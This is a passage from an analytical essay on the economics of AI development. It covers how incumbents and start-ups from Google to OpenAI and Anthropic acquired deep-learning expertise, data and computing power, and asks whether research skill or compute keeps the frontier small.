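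AlexNet's design differed little from that of networks Yann LeCun had built at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, in the 1990s. It was just much larger, with 60 million adjustable parameters compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. The three-person Toronto team trained it on two gaming graphics cards. This wasn't a secret method either, since Hinton had told about a thousand machine-learning researchers in 2009 to buy such cards. Almost any technology company could have afforded to do the same.

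Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever then formed DNNresearch, a company with no product, so that a larger firm could acquire it and hire them. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and the London start-up DeepMind bid for it at auction, and Google won with a reported $44 million, or nearly $15 million a person. At least one other bidder must have been willing to pay close to that, so the price didn't just reflect Google's enthusiasm.

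The bidders had good reason to think they could judge what they were buying. Microsoft had three years of results in speech, and in October 2012 its head of research, Rick Rashid, had publicly demonstrated a system that translated spoken English into Mandarin. Google had the Toronto speech system, and its researchers had trained a network that learned to recognise cats from YouTube stills. DeepMind consisted largely of researchers in the field. Baidu is the least clear case, but it had recently hired Kai Yu, an experienced machine-learning researcher, and by September 2013 had opened a deep learning laboratory in Silicon Valley.

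All four bidders therefore had someone on staff who could recognize the value of the ImageNet result, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. IBM also had such people but didn't bid. Expertise may have been necessary to make a sensible bid, but it clearly wasn't enough to make a firm bid.

The price of expertise then rose quickly. In January 2014 Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, which had no product either. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), the researcher Yoshua Bengio estimated that there were only about 50 deep learning experts in the world, about a dozen of them at DeepMind. If Google wanted only the experts, it paid more than $30 million for each.

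Facebook started later, creating a deep learning group in September 2013 and hiring LeCun to run it. By then, its competitors' purchases had made it obvious that deep learning mattered. Facebook's approach suggests that a firm can hire absorptive capacity instead of building it slowly in-house.

Large firms could offer experts computing power as well as salaries. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to "run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's". Hinton's Toronto team had built AlexNet without Google's computers, but those computers helped Google hire the team.

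### What larger samples show

*The De-democratization of AI* covers far more firms, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ahmed and Wahed estimated how many papers companies would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. For each of ten AI conferences, they built a synthetic counterpart from 47 conferences in other areas of computer science, choosing the mix that best matched the AI conference before 2012. They then compared the two after 2012.

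The researchers estimated that 46 large technology firms together published about 44 extra papers a year at each AI conference. The figure falls to 22 if each paper's credit is divided among its authors and their employers. Two checks support the result. The researchers found no similar jump at software engineering conferences, and none when they treated 2009 as the start of the boom.

Large companies outside the technology sector showed no discernible increase in conference papers. They were on the same Fortune Global 500 list as the technology firms and many had plenty of cash, so money alone evidently wasn't enough. Within technology, the increase was concentrated in the largest firms. Across all companies it was 47 papers a year per conference, but without the ten largest technology firms it was 20.

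Ahmed and Wahed think access to computing power explains much of this. They note that the increase was small until 2014, while training on graphics cards was still fairly uncommon, and grew from 2016 as specialised chips became available. But firms also needed time to find and train people, which would produce a similar delay. Companies wrote about 41 of the extra papers a year with universities, mostly the top 50, and only 8 alone. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that companies contributed computing power and data, while universities contributed scientists with tacit knowledge of deep learning. If so, many companies were still short of that knowledge well after 2012.

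The study has two weaknesses as a test of absorptive capacity. It doesn't measure what each firm knew before 2012, and it takes its large firms from a 2018 list, which includes some that grew large during the boom. It also counts papers, and a firm can publish many without building anything useful.

Shen (2026), in *How to grow new applications out of old research?*, studied how firms built on their own earlier work in deep learning. Shen used difference-in-differences, which compares how one group changed after an event with how an unaffected group changed over the same period. When it became clear that deep learning had more applications than expected, firms greatly increased their follow-up investment. They also published much of the new work, which encouraged outsiders to develop applications that the firms could learn from.

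This suggests that the early research was useful, but not that the firms had foreseen its value. They waited for a signal like everyone else, and then had their earlier research to build on. The study can't show how firms with no earlier deep learning research would have done, which is the most important comparison for the theory.

Companies may have benefited from publishing their AI research. Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, tracked AI papers that companies published between 2006 and 2017, the later papers that cited them, and related patents. As the number of citing papers grew, both the original firm and outsiders took out more patents, but the relationship was significantly stronger for the original firm. Because the original firm already understood its idea, it could apparently make better use of the work others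 built on it.

Free software seems to have had a similar effect. In 2015, Google released its deep learning software, TensorFlow, to everyone. *Engineering value* (2022) uses LinkedIn records to measure the AI skills of companies' employees, and finds that the release was associated with an increase in market value of about $11 million for each 1% more AI skills a firm had. The two-firm model would predict roughly this result, since the firm with more people able to use the software gained more from it. But between 2014 and 2017, differences in firms' AI skills did not explain differences in how productively they generated revenue, so investors may have been paying for gains that had not yet occurred.

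### Did success make people slower to change?

If prior knowledge can mislead, the most successful researchers in older kinds of machine learning should have had trouble adapting to deep learning. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tested this on 5,359 scientists who published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. They followed the scientists' papers at these conferences until 2022 and used software that compares the meaning of texts to score, from 0 to 100, how closely each year's work resembled the scientist's earlier work.

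Previously successful scientists adapted more slowly, but this depends on what counts as success. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with a score about three points higher, meaning less change. Citations mattered much less, with a difference of only 1.5 points between the bottom and top of the citation ranking. These estimates compare each scientist's own record across years, so they are weaker evidence on how the field's leading scientists differed from everyone else.

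After 2013, a score ten points higher for sticking to familiar work was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower, but also with about 0.28 more papers a year. Bao and colleagues estimate that the decline in topics' popularity accounts for only about a fifth of the difference in citation rank. That difference was near zero until 2015, so a productive scientist who carried on as before would have had little warning, and might reasonably have preferred the extra papers anyway.

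The kind of prior knowledge also mattered. Scientists whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published about 0.16 more papers a year after 2013 than otherwise similar colleagues. Applying any of this directly to firms would be risky because a firm, unlike an individual scientist, can replace its experts in support vector machines with deep learning specialists. But the difference in publications does support counting only closely related research towards a firm's absorptive capacity.

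### IBM, Nuance and Bell Labs

IBM is the strongest evidence against the idea that early expertise secures a lasting lead. It had a Toronto intern at the start, and its researcher Brian Kingsbury gave an overview of neural networks for speech with Deng and Hinton in 2013. Deng also reports that IBM researchers reduced the error rate on a test of telephone speech from 14.5% with the older method to 10.4% by combining two kinds of neural network. IBM's researchers did good work and kept up with the field, but the company is not a frontier developer today.

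One possible reason is that IBM mainly served other businesses and had no mass consumer service that could immediately use better speech or image recognition. Another is the success of Watson, its question-answering system, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson relied mostly on older methods, so its success may have made IBM less inclined to start again with new ones. That would fit the work on incumbents' beliefs, but explanations like these are easy to make up after the fact.

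Nuance, the leading supplier of speech recognition software, had even more experience with speech. Neural networks gave no company a lasting advantage over Nuance in speech alone, because the whole industry was using them by 2014. But Nuance sold speech recognition as a product, whereas Google and Microsoft could give it away to make their other products more useful, and could use the same methods for images and text. In 2021 Microsoft agreed to buy Nuance for $19.7 billion, largely for its business with hospitals and doctors. Nuance had lost its technical lead, but its customer base was still valuable, as one would expect from Teece's work on complementary assets.

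Bell Labs took up neural networks too early. LeCun joined it in 1988, and his neural network once read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. The method then did badly on larger and more complex images, and researchers lost interest again. LeCun was at New York University when deep learning took off, and Facebook hired him. AT&T had paid for some of the most relevant research in the world but was benefiting little from it in 2012, presumably because a firm loses absorptive capacity when the people who have it leave.

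### Money, data and ready uses

Several rival explanations fit the early adopters about as well as prior research does. The table gives a rough judgement of what each firm discussed here had when DNNresearch came up for auction.

| Firm | Neural-network expertise | Search engine or other mass consumer service | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Bought DNNresearch and later DeepMind |
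| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Bid for DNNresearch and extended deep learning to translation and search |
| Baidu | Some | Yes | Bid for DNNresearch and opened a Silicon Valley laboratory |
| DeepMind | Yes | No | Bid for DNNresearch and later sold itself to Google |
| IBM | Yes, in speech | No | Kept publishing but did not stay in front |
| Facebook | Little | Yes | Hired LeCun and set up a group in 2013 |
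| Nuance | Mainly in older speech methods | No | Sold itself to Microsoft |

Cash is the weakest of the rival explanations, at least for 2012. Hundreds of companies could have paid $44 million, but the rich companies outside technology didn't respond. Cash mattered more as prices rose, because few firms could have spent $400 million on DeepMind.

Private data may better explain why some firms took up deep learning first. Any researcher could get the ImageNet photographs, but not recordings of voice searches or records of what people clicked. In 2013 Microsoft researchers used click records to train networks that matched searches to web pages. Jee and Sohn treat large private datasets as the key complementary asset of the firms that published AI research, since a firm needs data both to do the research and to profit from it.

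The best rival explanation is probably that some firms could use deep learning immediately. Three of the four bidders for DNNresearch (Google, Microsoft and Baidu) had search engines. If better recognition of speech, images and text raised revenue by 1%, a company with $40 billion in sales would gain $400 million a year, about what Google paid for DeepMind, while a company with $40 million in sales would gain $400,000. A large search company could therefore rationally pay far more than a smaller company for the three people at DNNresearch, even if it understood their work no better than anyone else.

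Facebook, which already had the users, acquired the expertise within about a year of the auction. DeepMind had expertise but no comparable business, and sold itself to Google, which had one. These cases, along with IBM's, suggest that having ready uses for deep learning mattered more than early expertise. But seven firms are far too few to establish which mattered more, especially since Google and Microsoft had both.

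These firms are also mostly famous, and much of their history comes from people who were there and did well out of it. Suppose fifty companies had employed neural-network researchers in 2008 and only five had profited. Those five would look just as these firms do now, and each could credit its success to those researchers, such as an intern from Toronto. A fair test of whether employing them helped would have to include the other forty-five companies.

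### Which predictions held

The absorptive capacity theory predicted fairly well which firms would move first. The early speech groups and the bidders for DNNresearch had people who understood the new work, and none of the firms in the table got ahead by buying chips alone. The theory predicted less well which firms would keep their lead. Interns and new hires also brought much of the relevant knowledge, so firms did not need a long record of in-house research on neural networks.

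Complementary assets also helped firms. Google and Microsoft benefited from their users, data and existing products, and Nuance's medical customers remained valuable even as its technical lead lost value.

Up to 2016, the main beneficiaries of deep learning were established technology companies, which hired the newcomers or bought their firms. Many older AI skills did lose value, but the prediction that competence-destroying change favours newcomers mostly failed. This supports the idea that the outcome depends on whether incumbents can get the new skills. The prediction that a new architecture would favour newcomers also failed in speech, where the network fitted into the existing system. That prediction was more likely to hold in vision, where one network trained on raw pixels replaced several hand-designed steps, but Google and Microsoft also adopted this approach quickly.

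Christensen's theory hardly applies, because deep learning was better from the start by the measures that users of speech and image recognition cared about. Google's purchases fit Gilbert and Newbery's argument that an incumbent will outbid others to keep a rival out, but Google would have wanted these researchers even if it had no rivals. The replacement effect gave Google little reason to delay, because better speech and image recognition made search more useful and put little of its profit at risk. Google would have a much stronger reason to delay a system that answered people's questions directly, because they would then have less need to look at search results and advertisements.

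## Why did Google's transformer help new firms reach the frontier?

Google invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also had a capable chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not release its own. OpenAI and Anthropic, both much younger than Google, then used the transformer to reach the frontier.

### From the transformer to ChatGPT

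In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer while looking for a better way to translate text. Existing language networks read words one after another, which was slow and wasted chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. A transformer takes in many words together and learns which ones affect each other's meaning. In "the animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", "it" means the animal, but changing "tired" to "wide" makes "it" mean the street. One of the eight, Llion Jones, recalled in a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023) that dropping word-by-word reading "sounded mad" to colleagues.

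On 28 January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which people judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for the next-best chatbot.

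In the announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong explained that Google was withholding a demonstration because of concerns about safety and bias. They also thanked Ilya Sutskever for comments on a draft of the paper. Sutskever had left Google more than four years earlier to help found OpenAI, which later became a competitor.

Google introduced LaMDA, Meena's successor, in May 2021. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a version with 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, that could consult a search system before replying. Even so, only 73.2% of its replies containing factual statements could be traced to a known source, and the researchers called their work a recipe for eventually making finished products.

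Two of the chatbot's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it much sooner. De Freitas had started Meena as a side project, and Shazeer was one of the eight transformer authors. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, they asked Google to give outside researchers access, to add the chatbot to its voice assistant and later to hold a public demonstration. Executives refused, and in late 2021 the two left to found Character, a chatbot company.

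OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and asked users for feedback (OpenAI, 2022). According to an account of the launch quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

### Why Google waited

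The best evidence that Google was protecting its search profits comes from 2021, when its search team proposed that a chatbot greet people on the results page and answer their questions directly. A former employee told Bloomberg Businessweek, in an article reposted by Administrata, that managers worried about accuracy. But even a chatbot that worked perfectly would have threatened the business of showing advertisements among links. Search brought in more than $198 billion in 2024, almost 60% of sales at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

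In its 2023 monopoly case against Google, the US Justice Department similarly argued that Google could only have responded to Microsoft and OpenAI so quickly if it had been holding the technology back (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Google's speed is weak evidence of this, because the products weren't very good. Its preview of Bard contained factual errors, and by October 2023 its AI search was still an optional trial in three countries. The judge found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, but AI was only "a blip" in that part of the case, according to Tech Policy Press.

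In 2020, Google executives rejected a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager. Search profits don't explain this decision either, since a demonstration for researchers would hardly have reduced Google's advertising revenue.

Google's executives gave much the same explanation. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, testified that the company was worried about "factuality and toxicity". Entrepreneur reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff after ChatGPT's release that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". They had an obvious interest in saying this, but Google had been similarly cautious before chatbots were a threat. In 2012 executives held back a database of facts for search because it produced an error in an internal presentation, although staff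 had measured its accuracy at over 95%.

Companies with no search business to protect were cautious too. OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model from the public in case people used it to produce deceptive or abusive text. Yann LeCun said Meta's chatbot, Blenderbot, was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had a first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it.

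Reputation and profit are hard to separate in Google's case, though. An embarrassing chatbot that drove away 1% of Google's search revenue would have cost it about $2 billion a year, whereas OpenAI had no search revenue to lose. Both explanations predict that Google would change its mind once ChatGPT appeared, because waiting no longer protected search from a rival and the reputational risk had fallen. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out that ChatGPT would take criticism that Google would otherwise have received, and would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots.

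Another explanation is that Google's researchers were too removed from its products. Former employees described several layers of management approval and researchers preoccupied with publishing papers. Illia Polosukhin, a co-author of the transformer paper, said Google doesn't act on an idea unless it is "a billion-dollar business". Search engineers had to show that they had made something else faster before they could add a feature.

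However, Google did get transformers into its products when they fitted what was already there. *Google, ChatGPT, and the challenge of innovation at a large firm* (McDonald, 2025) gives the example of BERT, a 2018 transformer model that helped search understand queries. The voice assistant team also experimented with LaMDA. Henderson and Clark's distinction between a product's parts and their arrangement seems to explain this better than a general failure to pass on research. BERT improved one part of search, while a chatbot would have replaced the list of links that the rest of the business depended on.

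Google also seems to have doubted that the technology was worth much. Speaking at Stanford, its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google hadn't taken the transformer very seriously, had invested too little in computing to scale it, and had been "too scared" to show people chatbots because they say dumb things (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). In 2020, the same year as Google's chatbot Meena, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Brin was speaking with hindsight, and the betting pool suggests that OpenAI didn't foresee the demand for a chatbot either. But OpenAI had already invested heavily in larger models, which it could do without knowing what the product would be.

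Google probably made most of its early refusals because it worried about its reputation. Once the proposal was to change the results page itself, it also had search profits to protect. Neither reason explains why Google was slow to pay for larger models, since it could have trained them without releasing them. Brin's admission is the most convincing explanation for that delay.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic got their expertise

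OpenAI's founders gave it absorptive capacity from the start. A group including Elon Musk founded it in 2015, partly in response to Google's growing strength in AI. Sutskever, its first research director, had worked on AlexNet and was one of the three people Google had acquired with DNNresearch. Brin credited OpenAI's success partly to "our people like Ilya". When Google published the transformer, OpenAI therefore had people who could recognize its uses, and it released its first transformer language model, GPT, a year later.

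OpenAI didn't need many researchers to build on the transformer. In 2023 it had about 150 AI researchers, while an estimate from LinkedIn profiles put the number of people working on AI at Google at 7,133. The two figures count slightly different things, but the difference is enormous. In the two-firm model, Google's much larger research effort should have let it absorb more of what others published, and it may well have done so. Google struggled with the last step in Cohen and Levinthal's definition of absorptive capacity, applying the knowledge commercially.

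Former OpenAI staff repeated the pattern when they founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had led research at OpenAI and had earlier worked at Google and at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory. His co-founders included Tom Brown, the lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had helped work out how a model's performance improves with its size, data and training compute. Much of what they knew about training very large models was presumably tacit. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month as Bard.

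Anthropic's founders brought their knowledge with them, and the firm's quick start is evidence that the ability to use outside research doesn't have to be built slowly and in-house.

But expertise alone wasn't enough to reach the frontier. All eight transformer authors had left Google by July 2023, and several founded AI companies, including Character and Cohere. These founders understood the transformer as well as anyone, and investors valued their companies at about $4.1 billion in total. None of those companies is a frontier developer today. Some never tried to be, since one author went into biotechnology and another into blockchain, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had some advantage besides expertise.

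One difference was how much backing the start-ups received from cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied it with data centres, then invested billions more and put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic and provided it with computing power. The start-ups could therefore rent data centres they could never have built in time, although this dependence raises competition concerns. They needed less help with distribution, at least at first, because ChatGPT attracted users without it.

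Google was thus supplying a competitor. Fortune (2025) lists a chip deal with Anthropic among the things that reassured investors about Google's position in AI. Google could earn money from the chips even if its customers used another company's models.

### Google's recovery

Google stumbled at first, but if it had been in the position of Kasper or Polaroid, it would probably have kept falling behind after 2022. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google moved more than 1,000 engineers, about a fifth of those working on search, to generative AI with only vague instructions. It reportedly gave the Bard team 100 days to produce a competitor. In 2024 its AI products generated images of racially diverse Nazis and advice to eat rocks.

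Google also reorganised in 2023, merging Google Brain, where most of its transformer and chatbot work had been done, with DeepMind, according to Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race*. The combined laboratory built Gemini, now Google's main family of models. By March 2025, Gemini was among the top models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, according to Quartz. Gemini 3, released that November, persuaded many observers that Google was no longer behind. By May 2026, 900 million people regularly used the Gemini app, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

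Brin attributes the recovery to Google's long history of neural-network research, the AI chips it had been designing for about twelve years, and its data centres. Kantrowitz (2025) partly credits luck. The merger may also have helped, but it coincided with a lot of new spending and attention from senior managers, so it is hard to say how much. Google also bought back some of the expertise it had lost. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character's technology and brought back Shazeer and De Freitas.

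Unlike Polaroid's film business, Google's older assets have kept their value so far. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) notes that Google had scale, distribution and cash that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked, but also "a vast empire it has to defend". In a September 2025 ruling quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025), the judge in Google's monopoly case found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search. Google may have overestimated the danger to its profits in 2021, or it may have responded just in time.

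Yet Google has not regained the clear lead it once had. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These rankings change every few months, and Google is still one of the three leading developers. But Google might have expected to stay ahead of the two start-ups, since it invented the transformer, had far more researchers and designed its own chips.

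Google was therefore delayed rather than defeated. It understood the technology and recovered within about three years once it had a reason to hurry, but the delay hurt it because people with the necessary knowledge were already working elsewhere. The delay drove away Shazeer and De Freitas, but it can't explain OpenAI's expertise, since Sutskever left before the transformer existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks Google could have smashed his company if it had taken it seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). Google could perhaps have taken most of OpenAI's customers, but even if it had released Meena in 2020, OpenAI would still have had the transformer paper, researchers who knew what to do with it, and Microsoft's data centres.

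## Is it research skill or computing power that keeps the frontier small?

Computing power probably accounts for most of the improvement in the best language models between 2022 and early 2025, but that doesn't mean a firm can reach the frontier just by buying it. OpenAI had both researchers who understood the transformer and Microsoft's data centres, so we can't tell from its success which it needed more.

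### What more compute bought

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most careful attempt to determine whether leading developers have techniques that others lack or just more compute. It uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The analysis required each model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. It also required each model's training compute, estimated as six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text.

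They then ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors when the others stay the same:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They suit test scores because a score can't pass 100%, so each extra point is harder to gain near the top. The models are divided into three periods, and all models from the same period share a period effect, which reflects industry-wide algorithmic progress. The developer effect reflects whatever makes one firm's models consistently better than others of the same date and training compute, such as better data or engineering. The model effect is the part of a model's result that the other terms don't explain.

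Multiplying compute by 10 adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a score. Shared progress between the first and last periods added about 0.69, the same as multiplying compute by about 7.5 (10^(0.69/0.79)). That gain would raise a score of 50%, which has log-odds of 0, to about 67%.

Over the same time, the training compute of the best model in the data grew about 5,000-fold. The base-10 logarithm of 5,000 is 3.7, and an increase of that size adds 2.9 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 20% to about 82%. The table shows the other gains converted in the same way. Mertens and colleagues measured the developer effects relative to small developers.

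| Gain | Equivalent increase in compute | Added log-odds | What a score of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's developer effect | 2.3 times | 0.28 | 25% |
| Shared progress | 7.5 times | 0.69 | 33% |
| Microsoft's developer effect | 60 times | 1.41 | 51% |
| Growth in the best models' compute | 5,000 times | 2.92 | 82% |

Mertens and colleagues attribute roughly 80 to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute. They compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. Effects specific to each model subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 compared less well with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 did with Meta's.

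Compute matters much less across the whole sample, where it explains 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explain 14%, and nearly half is unexplained. Two models from the same firm can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into a higher score, even after allowing for their release dates. A firm therefore doesn't bring the same skill to every model, and some of what looks like skill may be luck.

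Skill matters most for small models. The compute needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold among major developers, and shared progress and firms' own techniques contributed about equally. Microsoft, for example, had one of the two largest developer effects, but it used its techniques mainly on small models and is not one of the leading developers.

### How reliable the estimate is

Llama 2 was well behind the frontier when it came out in 2023, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. The 5,000-fold growth is measured from Llama 2, so both compute and scores must have grown less at the frontier. Compute's share of the improvement was not necessarily smaller, though.

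Estimates of training compute for closed models are also partly guesswork. For 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, looks too high. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that all the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2024 were equivalent to 386,000 Nvidia H100s. At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a fairly typical rate, all those chips would have needed about ten months to train GPT-4.5, with none left for other work. But OpenAI released the model in February 2025 and also needed chips to serve ChatGPT's users.

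If the true figure was a tenth as large, extra compute would still account for most of the improvement, adding 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, assuming the same slope of 0.79. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model in the last period, and extra compute added 1.5. Their table gives the total improvement as 2.5, but its parts add up to 1.2 and the two models' scores imply about 1.8, which makes this check less reassuring.

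A bigger problem is that the slope is lower among the 61 larger models from major developers, where ten times as much compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, 5,000 times as much compute would raise a score from 20% to 58%, rather than 82%, and would account for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Shared progress would be worth about a 50-fold increase in compute, rather than 7.5-fold. This lower slope is also uncertain, because it is based on so few models and because overestimates of closed models' compute would tend to flatten it. But these models are the most like those at the frontier, so "most" is a safer summary than "80 to 90%".

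The data also end before much of the growth in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used for reasoning. When they included these models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, but it also requires good problems and a way of grading answers that the model can't cheat, so its growth since then could have made either compute or skill more important.

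Some of the developer effects may not reflect research skill. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make a developer look efficient because the stronger model's training compute isn't counted. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written. Nvidia made the smallest model to reach 15%, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. The compute recorded for Minitron 4B is enough for only about 100 billion tokens of training, so it seems to cover the retraining alone.

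The estimated developer effects are also least precise for the firms that matter most here. OpenAI's central estimate is about ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the 95% range runs from about a fifth to more than 500 times. The effects for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically significant either. The data are therefore consistent with either a large skill advantage at the frontier or none.

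Finally, the data include only developers that released a working model. The regression can therefore show what separates firms that already know how to make a language model, but not what a firm without that knowledge could do with the same chips. Many developers in the sample also hadn't trained a model from scratch. Some 770 of the models derive from 211 base models, so a small developer that adapted someone else's model gets credit for that model's compute.

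### Who has the computing power and what it costs

Five American developers probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated, in H100 equivalents, how much each used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
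| Meta's AI laboratory | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google and Meta are especially wide because, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, a company's laboratory doesn't get all of the company's chips. Google, for example, rents many of its chips to other firms.

The firms that own the most chips are not the same as the firms with the best models. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, according to *Who owns the world's compute?*, also from Epoch AI. About three-quarters of Google's capacity came from chips it designed itself. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little and rented nearly everything they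 used. Yet the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which suggests that owning chips is not enough to produce a leading model. Those three owners may, however, have preferred to rent out their chips, and Microsoft and Amazon also hold stakes in the firms they rent to.

Epoch AI thinks the leading developers probably use less than half of all AI compute. But their share is growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. New capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. If this continues, newcomers will find less capacity left to rent.

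Computing capacity is already expensive at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, which it blamed mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing. A newcomer without such long-term contracts would presumably pay the higher short-term price for all its computing.

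The cost of staying at the frontier has risen sharply. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and, by You's estimate, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 90 times the 2023 figure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion to build. In April 2026 the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

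These totals cover much more than training finished models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Much of the rest was probably for experiments. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. A newcomer that budgeted only for the final run would therefore badly underestimate the cost.

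The rise in cost suggests that the answer has changed. Hundreds of companies could have spent $433 million on compute in 2023, just as hundreds could have paid $44 million for Hinton's company in 2012. Very few did, so lack of money can't be the main reason there were so few frontier developers then. Hardly any company could start spending $40 billion a year on compute today, however good its researchers are.

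### Why skill and compute go together

Skill and compute are probably complements, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that has the other. One reason is that large clusters of chips are hard to use. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers have to split it among thousands and keep them all supplied with data. They also have to find and fix the problems caused when chips fail during training. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about why universities fell behind companies in computing power, and it attributes the gap only partly to money. The paper describes running large clusters as a discipline of its own that requires dedicated staff. Much of the software was immature at the time, and firms often built their own.

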